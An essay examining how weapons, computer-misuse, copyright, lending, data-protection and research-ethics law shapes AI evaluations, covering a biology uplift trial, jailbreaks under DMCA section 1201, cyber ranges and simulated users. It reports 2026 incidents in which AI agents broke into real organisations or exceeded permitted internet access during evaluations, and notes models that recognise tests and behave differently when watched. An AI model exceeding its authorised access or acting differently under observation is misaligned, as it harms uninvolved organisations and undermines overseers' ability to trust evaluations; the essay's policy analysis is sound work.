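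The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also depends on purpose. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless a country intends them for permitted purposes, such as research, medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and holds only types and amounts consistent with those purposes. Its rules are stricter for chemicals on its first schedule, which have few peaceful uses. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of these a year for research or medicine without an international declaration, but a country may make them for protective purposes only at facilities it has approved. A safety experiment involving such a chemical would raise the question of which purpose it served.

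Neither convention mentions AI or prohibits anyone from evaluating it. The conventions affect an experiment only when someone makes or keeps real agents or chemicals, so they don't restrict asking a model questions and grading its replies. Making or keeping a small amount for a well-documented protective study could be lawful, but building a finished biological weapon to prove that a model's instructions work would not be.

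The conventions bind governments, which apply them to individuals through national law. In the United States, it is a crime to possess a biological agent unless a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, reasonably justifies its type and quantity. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 has a similar test. American law also has a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory must register with the government before holding one, the FBI must vet everyone who will have access, and some experiments need advance approval.

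These rules were written for professionals and are poorly suited to the experiment that would be most informative about AI. That experiment would be to give many beginners a dangerous agent and a chatbot, but no expert help, and see how far they got.

### The trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless version of this experiment. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to showing what the models could contribute than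 a test of the public products would have.

The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured a sample of RNA. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instruction. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

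The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

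Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for all but one step. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the results and estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with either a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit.

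A result of "no significant difference" offers little reassurance here. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect that a security agency would care about.

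The estimate of 1.4 also applies to one task, and a weapon would require many. If a helper made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, that person would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence is lower, at 1.32, and its interval is also wide. There were only nine completions across the two groups, too few to show whether small advantages accumulate over several tasks.

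### Whether harmless tasks miss the hardest steps

Hong and colleagues explain their choice of tasks as risk mitigation and do not cite a legal prohibition. The cells carried no human pathogens, and the bacteria and virus were kinds that do not cause disease. The researchers also designed the tasks to be unconnected, so that completing all five would not produce anything dangerous.

Even without laws on dangerous agents, an ethics board would be very unlikely to let 153 beginners practise on a lethal virus. Most of what the trial left untested was therefore untested for practical reasons, and a legal exemption for evaluators would not change that. The nuclear case is different because the government already has people who can run the evaluations, and secrecy mainly prevents everyone else from learning the results.

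The argument for testing with harmless tasks is that they use many of the same skills as dangerous ones. Keeping cells alive takes much the same care whatever the cells are for, and no written exam can measure that skill. In the trial, models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks were much less help to beginners in the lab, which exam results had not predicted. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

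However, the trial left out some of what would make a real project difficult. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent. Hong and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the participants could run a laboratory or carry out a complete project without further expertise or resources. They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with better tools. Specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and Fable 5 appeared less than a year after the trial ended.

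The missing steps could make the trial's estimate too low or too high. Planning and finding suppliers depend largely on information, so a chatbot might help more with them than it did with the lab work. It might help less if the hardest steps depend on manual skill and long experience. The effect of AI varied even among the tasks in the trial, so there is little reason to expect the same figure for untested steps.

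It is also not obvious which steps are the hardest. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, a skill that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder than expected. Critics who say that the trial missed the decisive step may be right, but they would need evidence about which step that is.

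Some of that evidence could come from people who already work lawfully with dangerous agents. They could compare the harmless tasks with the real ones and publish only a general judgement of how similar they are, much as Li and colleagues used their 122 private questions to check the public ones. Their judgement would still be opinion rather than measurement, and experts have been wrong about this before. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

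## Computer-misuse and copyright law

Biology evaluators use harmless microbes mainly for safety. Evaluators who test whether a model can hack also use substitutes, but largely because breaking into a computer is generally a crime unless someone with authority over it has agreed. The same statutes, and a copyright law against breaking digital locks, can also worry researchers who only want to know whether a chatbot is biased or dishonest.

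### Whose permission counts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021), exceeding authorised access means using permitted access to get or change information that one is not entitled to get or change. A breach can lead to prosecution or a civil lawsuit.

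Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to do something in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that access and no consent from anyone who does. A tester can commit this offence without doing any damage, and good motives are no defence.

Under both laws, permission has to come from someone with authority over the computer that the tester enters. Suppose a developer hires a security firm to test whether its new model can break into hospital networks. The developer can let the firm attack the model, and it can build a mock hospital network for the model to attack, but its contract with the firm can't authorise an attack on a real hospital. Only the hospital can authorise that, and if it rents its servers, the firm may also need the hosting company's agreement.

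The law is less clear when nobody intended the intrusion. If an AI agent strays from the mock hospital into a real one, it is unclear whether the developer has committed the basic offence in either country, because both statutes depend on what a person intended and the British one also on what that person knew. An evaluator who notices the intrusion and lets the agent continue would have a much weaker defence.

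The British Act has no special defence for security research. The government asked for views on the Act in 2021 and consulted on it in 2023, according to the list of submissions on the *Public Policy* page of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Such a defence could help someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks its users' data, but it would be less useful to someone who tests for bias, because a biased answer may not count as a vulnerability.

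### Breaking a website's rules

An evaluator with an ordinary account may wonder whether breaking its terms of use is a crime. Christian Sandvig and other academics took this question to court in 2016, without having been prosecuted. They planned to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender, using fake job profiles that the sites' terms prohibited. Researchers who test AI systems for bias often use a similar method, submitting requests that differ only in a name or another personal detail. Sandvig and his colleagues argued that the CFAA was discouraging them from exercising their right to free speech.

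In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He therefore dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free-speech question, as *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* explains on Eric Goldman's blog. The researchers got the answer they wanted, but the law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

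A Supreme Court decision the following year applies nationwide. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not break this law by obtaining it for another. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

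The majority worried that the government's broader reading would criminalize millions of people who break rules on computer use. That reading would also have made guilt depend on whether an employer phrased a rule as a limit on use or on access. But Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not say how someone has to get past a closed "gate" to commit the offence. It is therefore uncertain when a contract can close a gate without a technical barrier.

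Most tests of a chatbot's answers look fairly safe under *Van Buren*. A subscriber who rewords a forbidden question until the model answers is using a service that is open to her, though for a purpose the company dislikes. She would be at greater legal risk if the answer contained another customer's files, since she was never entitled to see those. The outcome is less clear for a researcher who opens a second account after the company has banned her, because her password is valid but the company has told her to stay out.

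### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy protects researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of the type of device or service they tested, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

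Under the policy, breaking an access restriction in terms of service is also not enough by itself for a federal charge. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is close to what Sandvig had planned. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA, and they must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the specialists' advice.

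Suppose a recruitment firm's chatbot collects applicants' CVs, answers their questions and ranks the applicants for employers. A researcher discovers that a certain prompt makes it reveal other people's CVs. This is a security flaw in the ordinary sense, and the policy should protect her if she is careful. It would be safer for her to create two accounts and use one to try to read the CV submitted through the other. Reading strangers' CVs would invade their privacy, and it resembles the conduct that prosecutors are supposed to concentrate on under the policy, such as opening other users' emails.

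Another researcher submits identical CVs under men's and women's names and finds that the chatbot ranks the women lower. No security measure has failed, so this work may fall outside the definition. She could argue that discrimination makes a service unsafe, but the policy mentions safety only when describing how a researcher uses her findings. She must still be looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers this a gap in legal protection for research on discrimination and on toxic or inaccurate output. Her risk of federal prosecution still seems small, because she has used the chatbot as any applicant would and her fictional profiles are not enough for a charge.

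The chatbot might also give deceptive answers. If it tells an applicant that it has deleted a scan of his passport when it has kept the scan, the false answer conceals a security problem, and the policy may well cover a researcher who investigates it. If it falsely claims that a person has read his application, the policy probably doesn't cover the researcher. In both cases she has to compare the chatbot's statement with what happened, and the evidence may exist only in the firm's internal records. Accessing those records without permission is much more serious than breaching website terms, so she would badly need the policy's protection, which may not apply. A lawful test for deception may therefore depend on the firm's cooperation, unlike a test for bias.

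The policy does not prevent civil lawsuits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. It also has no effect on state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one, according to EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.)

In April 2024 HackerOne asked the Justice Department for a charging policy that would cover independent research on whether AI is trustworthy. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department later announced that it was exploring protections for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. Researchers cannot rely on such an announcement in court.

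Companies can permit tests of their own AI systems without waiting for the government. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a standard framework for authorising researchers who test AI in good faith. A company that adopts it can remove much of the doubt about tests of its own systems, but it can't authorise tests of anyone else's.

### The request for a copyright exemption

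Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Since copyright protects software, the ban can apply to a researcher who decrypts a program to look for flaws, even if she never distributes a copy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

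For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics supported him and wanted to extend the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover copyright infringement and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office stressing the value of such research.

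Opponents of an exemption for AI research included an association of app makers and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, and the licensing organisations feared that the exemption would let people break the locks on those too. They and a coalition of creative industries also argued that the real obstacle for the researchers was terms of use, and that the Copyright Office could not waive them.

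The Register largely accepted the argument about terms of use. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption because she did not think section 1201 was what prevented the research. Her analysis covered only generative AI that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, because the supporters' evidence was almost entirely about such services. In October 2024, the Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on her recommendations.

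### What the Copyright Office clarified

The supporters described three kinds of barrier: user accounts, limits on how quickly a user may send requests, and safeguards against harmful output. The Register considered whether getting past each one counts as circumvention under section 1201.

She agreed that a login is an access control and that hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers were opening new accounts after a ban, or using accounts in ways the terms prohibited, and did not propose to hack anything. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials does not circumvent a login, even when the user has no permission to use them.

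The Register of Copyrights doubted that rate limits control access to a copyrighted work, since they only require users to slow down. A user can "evade" such a limit with a program that waits longer after each error message, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one. The Register also doubted that switching IP addresses counted as circumvention, although she had little evidence about it.

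The safeguards the Register considered were filters on requests and answers, hidden instructions to the model, and training that teaches it to refuse. In her view, none of these is a lock, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts passes through them in ordinary use. She found no evidence that AI systems process "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get answers that the safeguards should prevent, differently from other prompts. She reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning (further training on new examples), partly because it can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

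The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Register of Copyrights about accounts and request limits. Unlike her, it thought that using jailbreak prompts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions was circumvention. The Register's interpretation should carry some weight in court, but a judge could still prefer NTIA's.

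The exemption's supporters lost, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that testers had "cause to celebrate", because anyone threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit for using these common techniques could cite the Register's analysis. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the post, had argued the Hacking Policy Council's case and so had a reason to look for good news, but his point is sound. The Register also thought an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal when it probably wasn't.

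NTIA and the Register also disagreed about whether fear of section 1201 was discouraging research. NTIA believed the academics who said it was. The Register wanted an example of a project abandoned for this reason, and nobody supplied one. Researchers in one study largely left out Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Midjourney banned an artist who was investigating whether its images copied protected works. He opened two more accounts and completed the project, and the Register saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened to sue him under section 1201.

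Discouraged research is hard to document because people rarely publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. But the academics could have described their own abandoned projects, and the examples they did give suggest that the problem was bans and suspensions, which an exemption from copyright law would not have prevented. The Register also noted that independent safety research concentrates on models that people can download, where the developer has no account to suspend.

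Section 1201 is more likely to prevent tests of AI that a manufacturer has locked inside a product. Suppose a phone app uses an encrypted model to check photographs of moles for signs of cancer. The security exemption may allow a researcher who has lawfully bought the phone to decrypt the model to look for security flaws. If she decrypts it to test whether it misses more cancers on dark skin, she may be breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for research that isn't about security. NTIA had asked the Register to interpret the security exemption as covering at least some research on biased output, but the Register declined, partly because nobody had asked for that exemption to be expanded.

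The Register did invite AI researchers to return with better evidence, and the next round is under way. In April, Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported that GitHub, which hosts software projects, was asking developers what to campaign for. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review, so security researchers should keep their exemption. The Office has sorted the new requests and the disputed renewal into ten classes and will take comments until 22 March 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

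An AI exemption would have a better chance if its supporters concentrated on locked products like the mole checker and could show that the lock had prevented a particular test. Focusing on such products would also avoid the Register's "significant reservations" about authorising people to use an AI company's servers without its permission, since answering their questions costs the company money.

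### Practice networks instead of live targets

Computer-misuse law affects tests of hacking ability much more than tests of what a chatbot says. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can take over a company's network can't legally let it attack a real company without permission. Instead, they use a cyber range, a practice network that their own organisation controls. They plant weaknesses in it, give the model hacking tools and a goal, and record how far it gets. Britain's AISI has a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control.

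A range would be useful even if the law allowed live attacks. Every model starts from the same position on a range. A real company fixes its weaknesses and replaces its machines, so a result from March might not be comparable with one from June. The evaluators also know what there is to find and can measure partial progress. A model that gets through 20 of the 32 steps has shown much more than one that stops at the third, although both failed to take over the network.

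However, AISI's range has no active defenders. At a well-run company, security staff may notice an intruder and shut down the compromised machine. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, and that discovery ended the attack. An attacker technically capable of every step would then complete the sequence about 19 per cent of the time, or about 72 per cent if the chance of discovery were 1 per cent. A model's score on an undefended range is therefore a poor guide to its chances against a company unless one knows how likely the company is to detect an intruder.

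The range can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A criminal might help the model when it gets stuck, or choose the most weakly defended of many companies to attack. Real networks may also contain easier routes that the range's designers missed.

The law allows evaluators to include defenders in their tests, either by hiring security staff to protect the range or by asking a company to have its team defend a copy of its network. Evaluators leave defenders out mostly for practical reasons, since such exercises take money and skilled people, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

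An attack on a real network can spread to suppliers, customers or patients, and an evaluator can't get consent from everyone it might reach. She can instead add simulated bystanders to the test range and see whether the model leaves them alone. But some models recognise tests, so a model might attack a simulated hospital because it has worked out that there are no patients, or spare it because it has worked out that it is being watched.

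### Tests that reached real organisations

Some tests in 2026 reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that OpenAI had authorised only in an isolated environment. OpenAI had the authority to permit attacks on its own test systems, but not on Hugging Face.

The restrictions that followed applied first to training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run exceeded its permitted internet access. OpenAI then said it would also pause tool-use evaluations of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Cyber evaluations usually depend on tools, so such a pause stops much of the work that would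 show how dangerous those models are.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's permission to run the evaluations did not cover those organisations' computers. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

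These pauses were voluntary, since no computer-misuse statute required the companies to stop testing on networks they controlled. The case for pausing is that the people at risk had never consented, and that another intrusion could have done them serious damage before anyone noticed. But a pause also stops the collection of evidence about a model's hacking ability just after the model has shown that it can break into real organisations. A narrower pause could have exempted tests on fully sealed ranges, provided the companies could be confident of the seal. Such tests would still have measured technical skill, but would have revealed little about how an agent behaves when it can reach strangers' computers. The incidents provided some evidence about that behaviour, which no evaluator could lawfully have set out to collect.

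## Data protection and research on people

The organisations that those agents broke into had never agreed to take part in a test. Other rules protect individuals from being drawn into tests without their agreement. Credit and data protection laws limit what evaluators may record about a person's race, religion or health, and research ethics rules limit what they may expose that person to. Both kinds of rules can also prevent evaluators from finding failures that harm the people the rules protect.

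### A lender that never recorded race

Suppose a company uses a model to decide who gets a car loan. Of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 are Black and 8,000 are white, and the model approves 6,000. It may have approved 60 per cent of each group, or it may have approved 600 Black applicants (30 per cent) and 5,400 white ones (67.5 per cent). If the company never recorded anyone's race, it can't tell which happened. Leaving race out of the model's inputs doesn't rule out the unequal result, because the model can use addresses or spending habits that differ between the groups.

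An American lender usually has no record of an applicant's race because it is generally not allowed to ask. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's sex, race, colour, religion or national origin, with a few exceptions, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*. For certain home loans, however, lenders must collect and keep this information, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency now responsible for Regulation B, explained in a rule (CFPB, 2017).

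The ban makes sense for a loan officer, who can't discriminate against an applicant because of his race if she doesn't know it. It protects people less well from a model, which can treat groups differently even without data on who belongs to them.

### The American exception for self-tests

In 2003 the Federal Reserve kept the ban for credit other than mortgages but let lenders ask about these traits as part of a self-test, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity*. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines a self-test narrowly. The lender must design and use it specifically to check its compliance with ECOA or Regulation B, and the test must produce facts that the lender couldn't have got from its loan files. Sending in fictitious applicants and surveying mortgage applicants both count.

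If a lender follows the rules and corrects any violation that the test shows more likely than not occurred, the results are privileged, and government agencies and applicants can't obtain them to prove a violation of ECOA. Without this privilege, a lender that tested for discrimination would be collecting evidence that could be used against it.

The privilege doesn't cover the most obvious test of a lending model, which is to run it on past applications and compare the results by group. The CFPB's commentary says that a statistical analysis of existing loan files is not privileged. Fictitious applicants are a limited replacement, because two who differ only in name will get the same score from a model that never sees names, even if it penalises everyone from mostly Black neighbourhoods.

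For a self-test, the company could instead ask its car-loan applicants their race and compare the answers with its loan decisions. The survey answers would be new information, but the loan decisions would remain unprivileged. Applicants could decline to answer, and those who answered might not be typical.

The privilege also discourages lenders from publishing test results, because a lender loses it by voluntarily disclosing any part of them to the public. The lender can still share the results with an outside auditor it has engaged to advise on compliance. It can also reveal that it ran a test, and the test's method and period are not privileged, so a careful lender might publish these details but withhold the results.

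### Whether an unintended disparity still counts

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under the effects test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if one of its practices harmed one group more than another without justification. The change took effect on 21 July, Consumer Finance Monitor reported.

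This probably weakens the incentive to test, and it may also narrow lenders' permission to ask about race. A self-test has to concern compliance with the law, so a study that looks only for unintended disparities may no longer qualify. The Federal Reserve (2003) described the exception for collecting data as covering a privileged self-test that meets the regulation's requirements. If the study doesn't qualify, the lender may have no right to ask about race. The lender could reply that it is looking for criteria chosen deliberately as a stand-in for race, which the new rule still treats as discrimination, but it would use much the same data to look for unintended disparities.

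The courts may restore the effects test. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in May include SolasAI, which makes software for finding bias in credit models, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Its business depends on lenders wanting such tests, so it has both knowledge of the subject and a financial interest. Written arguments in that case continue until January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed another challenge on 29 October.

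### The European exception for detecting bias

Unless an exception applies, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and analysing them. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these categories as race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify someone. The list does not include sex or age, so a European lender can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

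Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added an exception for providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes most credit scoring. The exception didn't cover deployers, the organisations that use these systems, so a bank that bought its scoring model from a software company couldn't rely on the exception to check how the model treated its own customers.

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their exception, and deployers of those systems now have one too, as do providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models the Act covers. They may use special-category data only where this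 is "strictly necessary" to find and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Six conditions apply to everyone who uses the exception:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
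- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- The data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Read literally, the fourth condition lets the bank check its model but stops it from giving an independent evaluator the data she would need to repeat the check. The text is unclear about whether a contractor working on the bank's instructions is an "other party". An evaluator could send the bank her analysis program and get back only totals for each group, but she would have to trust that the bank had run it on the right records. American law is less restrictive, since a lender keeps its privilege when it shows results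 to an outside auditor.

An academic with no connection to the bank is neither a provider nor a deployer, so she would need a different exception under the GDPR, such as explicit consent from the people concerned. The organisations that the Omnibus added have no obligation under Article 4a to look for bias.

Before the Omnibus became law, the EU's data protection authorities asked for its exception to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards, National Law Review reported. The final wording at least keeps "strictly necessary" throughout. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, still lists special-category data among the areas where the law "weakens or complicates" safeguards. EDRi has reason to be concerned, since far more organisations may now hold such data. But the EU's reason for the extension is also sound, because a deployer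 can introduce bias that the provider never saw, and a system outside the high-risk class can still treat people unfairly.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

An evaluator who has no data on a trait can try to infer it. A common American method estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a given neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there then has a 75 per cent chance of being Black, assuming that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

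The evaluator still has to turn these probabilities into approval rates. She can set a threshold, for example by counting everyone above 80 per cent as Black and leaving out the uncertain cases. Or she can use the probabilities as weights, so that our applicant counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) measured the error of both approaches on mortgage applications where the applicants' true race was on record. They inferred race from location alone. The threshold method generally exaggerated the racial gap in approvals, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while the weighted method tended to understate the gap.

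One error can arise because people whose race is easy to guess from their address live in the most segregated neighbourhoods, and their approval rates may differ from those of Black or white applicants elsewhere. The other arises in mixed neighbourhoods. If an area is half Black and half white, the weighted method splits every rejection there equally between the groups, even if all the rejected applicants were Black.

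A lender could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result from the same files by choosing its method. Using both methods and reporting the difference would be more honest, but the true figure may not lie between the two results. The study could measure the errors only because the law requires lenders to record race for home loans, and the errors might be larger or smaller for car loans.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban on processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, also covers data that reveal them indirectly. Guessing someone's ethnicity from their surname instead of asking therefore probably needs an exception too.

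### How much sensitive data a test needs

A database of people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation is dangerous. Someone could steal it, a future government could demand it, and a company could use it to discriminate in the way the test was meant to detect. Deleting the data after the test reduces these risks but also prevents anyone from checking the result.

A lender can test for disparities without such a database of all its customers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent, it needs about 1,500 people from each group. For a gap between 60 and 40 per cent, about 100 from each would be enough. A voluntary survey of a few thousand applicants, with answers kept from the staff who make lending decisions, would reveal most large disparities with fairly little loss of privacy. It would work less well for small minorities, which may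 have too few members among a lender's customers, and for groups with good reason to distrust anyone who asks.

### Experiments with children and people in crisis

A bias test puts the privacy of a lender's applicants at risk, but a test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal messages could endanger participants' lives. The direct experiment would recruit suicidal teenagers, let them talk to the chatbot and see whether it made some of them worse.

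In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. A review board must approve a study before it begins, and the risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. Participants must normally give informed consent. For research on children, researchers generally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The limits on risk are also stricter for children, especially if the child is unlikely to benefit.

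Asking for consent can distort this kind of test, because a teenager who knows that researchers are studying how a chatbot handles talk of suicide may write differently. Ethics boards can sometimes let researchers withhold this information, but usually only when the study carries minimal risk. Requiring a parent's permission also tends to exclude teenagers who have told a chatbot what they won't tell their parents.

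The Common Rule often doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own research. A developer can therefore release a chatbot to millions of teenagers without asking a review board, while a university researcher needs approval to watch 50 of them use it. This difference is a good reason to oversee developers more closely, but not to let researchers take greater risks. As with the biology trial that used harmless microbes, few responsible evaluators would run the most dangerous version of a study even if the law allowed it.

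Observing ordinary users would avoid deliberately exposing anyone to danger, but the study would have to be very large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A study that followed 1,000 typical users for a week would include, on average, one or two of them. OpenAI has many such conversations in its records, but they contain some of the most sensitive health information that people write down, and outsiders rarely see them.

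### How well simulated users match real ones

Evaluators therefore use simulated users. An adult may pose as a child, a clinician may write messages as a patient would, or another language model may play the user. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53 per cent of 1,200 replies to be harmful. This shows that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail, but the researchers chose prompts to test those safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real 13-year-old would get a harmful reply.

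Bean and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with real ones in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of invented medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used a language model. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 per cent. When another language model simulated the patient, the rate was about 61 per cent. A developer that relied on the simulation would have greatly overestimated how helpful its product was. Real people did worse partly because they often left out important details.

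Simulations can also make a system look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who carried out customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulations underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that simulated the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

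Neither study involved children or people in crisis, and simulations of them may well be less accurate. A suicidal person may hint, joke or change the subject, and may talk to the same chatbot for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that a short scripted test would miss.

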